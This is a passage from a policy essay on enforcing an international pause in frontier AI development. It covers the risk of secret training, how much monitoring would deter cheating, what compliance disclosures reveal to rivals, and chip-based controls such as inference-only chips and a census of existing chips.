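A state could also declare one model and train another in secret. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new work. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so catching up would take only 8.6 months if the follower resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

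The leader must detect the breach and restart its own programme within that time. Monitoring that takes ten months to find a secret project would be adequate at first but useless a year later. The margin in a schedule of duties would have to grow for the same reason.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of detecting a breach in time is enough to deter a rational government, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing that success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country would be willing to pay for. The inputs are illustrative, so the numbers matter less than the difference between deterring a breach and reliably stopping one.

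Joint tests cover only the models that states declare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on how computer chips are used also cover only monitored chips and can't rule out training in secret data centres. The parties would also need to locate the chips, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. A schedule without those measures would mostly restrain the states that intended to comply.

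### Disclosure that helps a rival

Other governments learn from a notification how far a country's developers have got, and they could learn from a review how the developers did it. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten security. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so if anything it overstates how long cooperation could last.

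The parties can limit what each duty reveals. In the schedule above, a first notice need only give the date and the threshold crossed. A rival would learn from it that the model scores between 15 and 30, a range equal to four months of progress, but not how the company trained it. Reviewers could examine the model on the developer's premises and give other governments only their conclusions. The World Internet Conference report suggests exploring privacy-preserving audits and hardware that can verify how it was used, but neither is ready to replace human reviewers.

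A notice would still reveal some useful information, since the company's name and the date could help a foreign intelligence service choose its target. This is a small drawback for a commercial model, which rivals can study after release anyway. The objection is much stronger for a military model, and states may well insist on exempting such models, which could leave the most dangerous systems outside the schedule.

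### Enforcing a long pause through chips

A state that distrusts inspections of models might accept controls on the chips needed to train them. More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026, and two of them explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train advanced models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but not practically train new ones. The pause might last ten years, and people could keep using the models they already had.

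The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes their mirrors. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which concludes that halting production is feasible. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that no single regulator controls the capital, fear and expertise behind the AI race. The concentrated supply chain partly answers this objection, because a few governments could stop the supply of new training chips even though they can't take back expertise.

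They would still have to deal with the chips already in use. In an op-ed in Mint, three of the researchers warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips, which would then be phased out. In the meantime, inspectors would have to verify that data centres were not using these chips for training, and the tools for this are unfinished. For a pause within the United States, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, a stopgap that needs less precise checks.

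Cheating would be hard to hide at first, but could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient. According to Nautilus, training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A run ten times as large would need about a million chips for the same length of time. If training efficiency tripled every year, the rate cited for MIRI's draft, the same result would take about 4,100 chips after five years and 17 after ten. If efficiency rose by only 30 percent a year, it would still take more than 70,000 chips after ten years.

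The pause would slow these gains, because researchers need training runs to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much. The Mint op-ed accepts that the pause's duration depends on these gains. As training came to need less computing power, older kinds of chip would also be sufficient, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that secret chip plants would then become feasible. A pause of several years therefore looks much easier to enforce than one of ten, unless governments also restrict research on training methods.

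Controls on chips would not block every way of advancing AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities may need to restrict inference as well as training, for example to prevent existing models from carrying out AI research. Limiting those models to inference-only chips would stop them from training a successor, but the models could still help design more efficient methods for someone with a hidden stock of training chips.

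The United States and China would both have to want the pause, and the researchers consider only that case. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future verification. That would preserve the bottleneck for now, but it would also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

Chip controls are too slow to deal with a model two months from the red line, because existing chips would keep working and factories would need time to switch production. Governments would have to directly halt training and use controls on the chip supply to keep the pause in force. The chip register would need to exist before then, since a state already planning to cheat would have a strong reason to leave some of its chips out.
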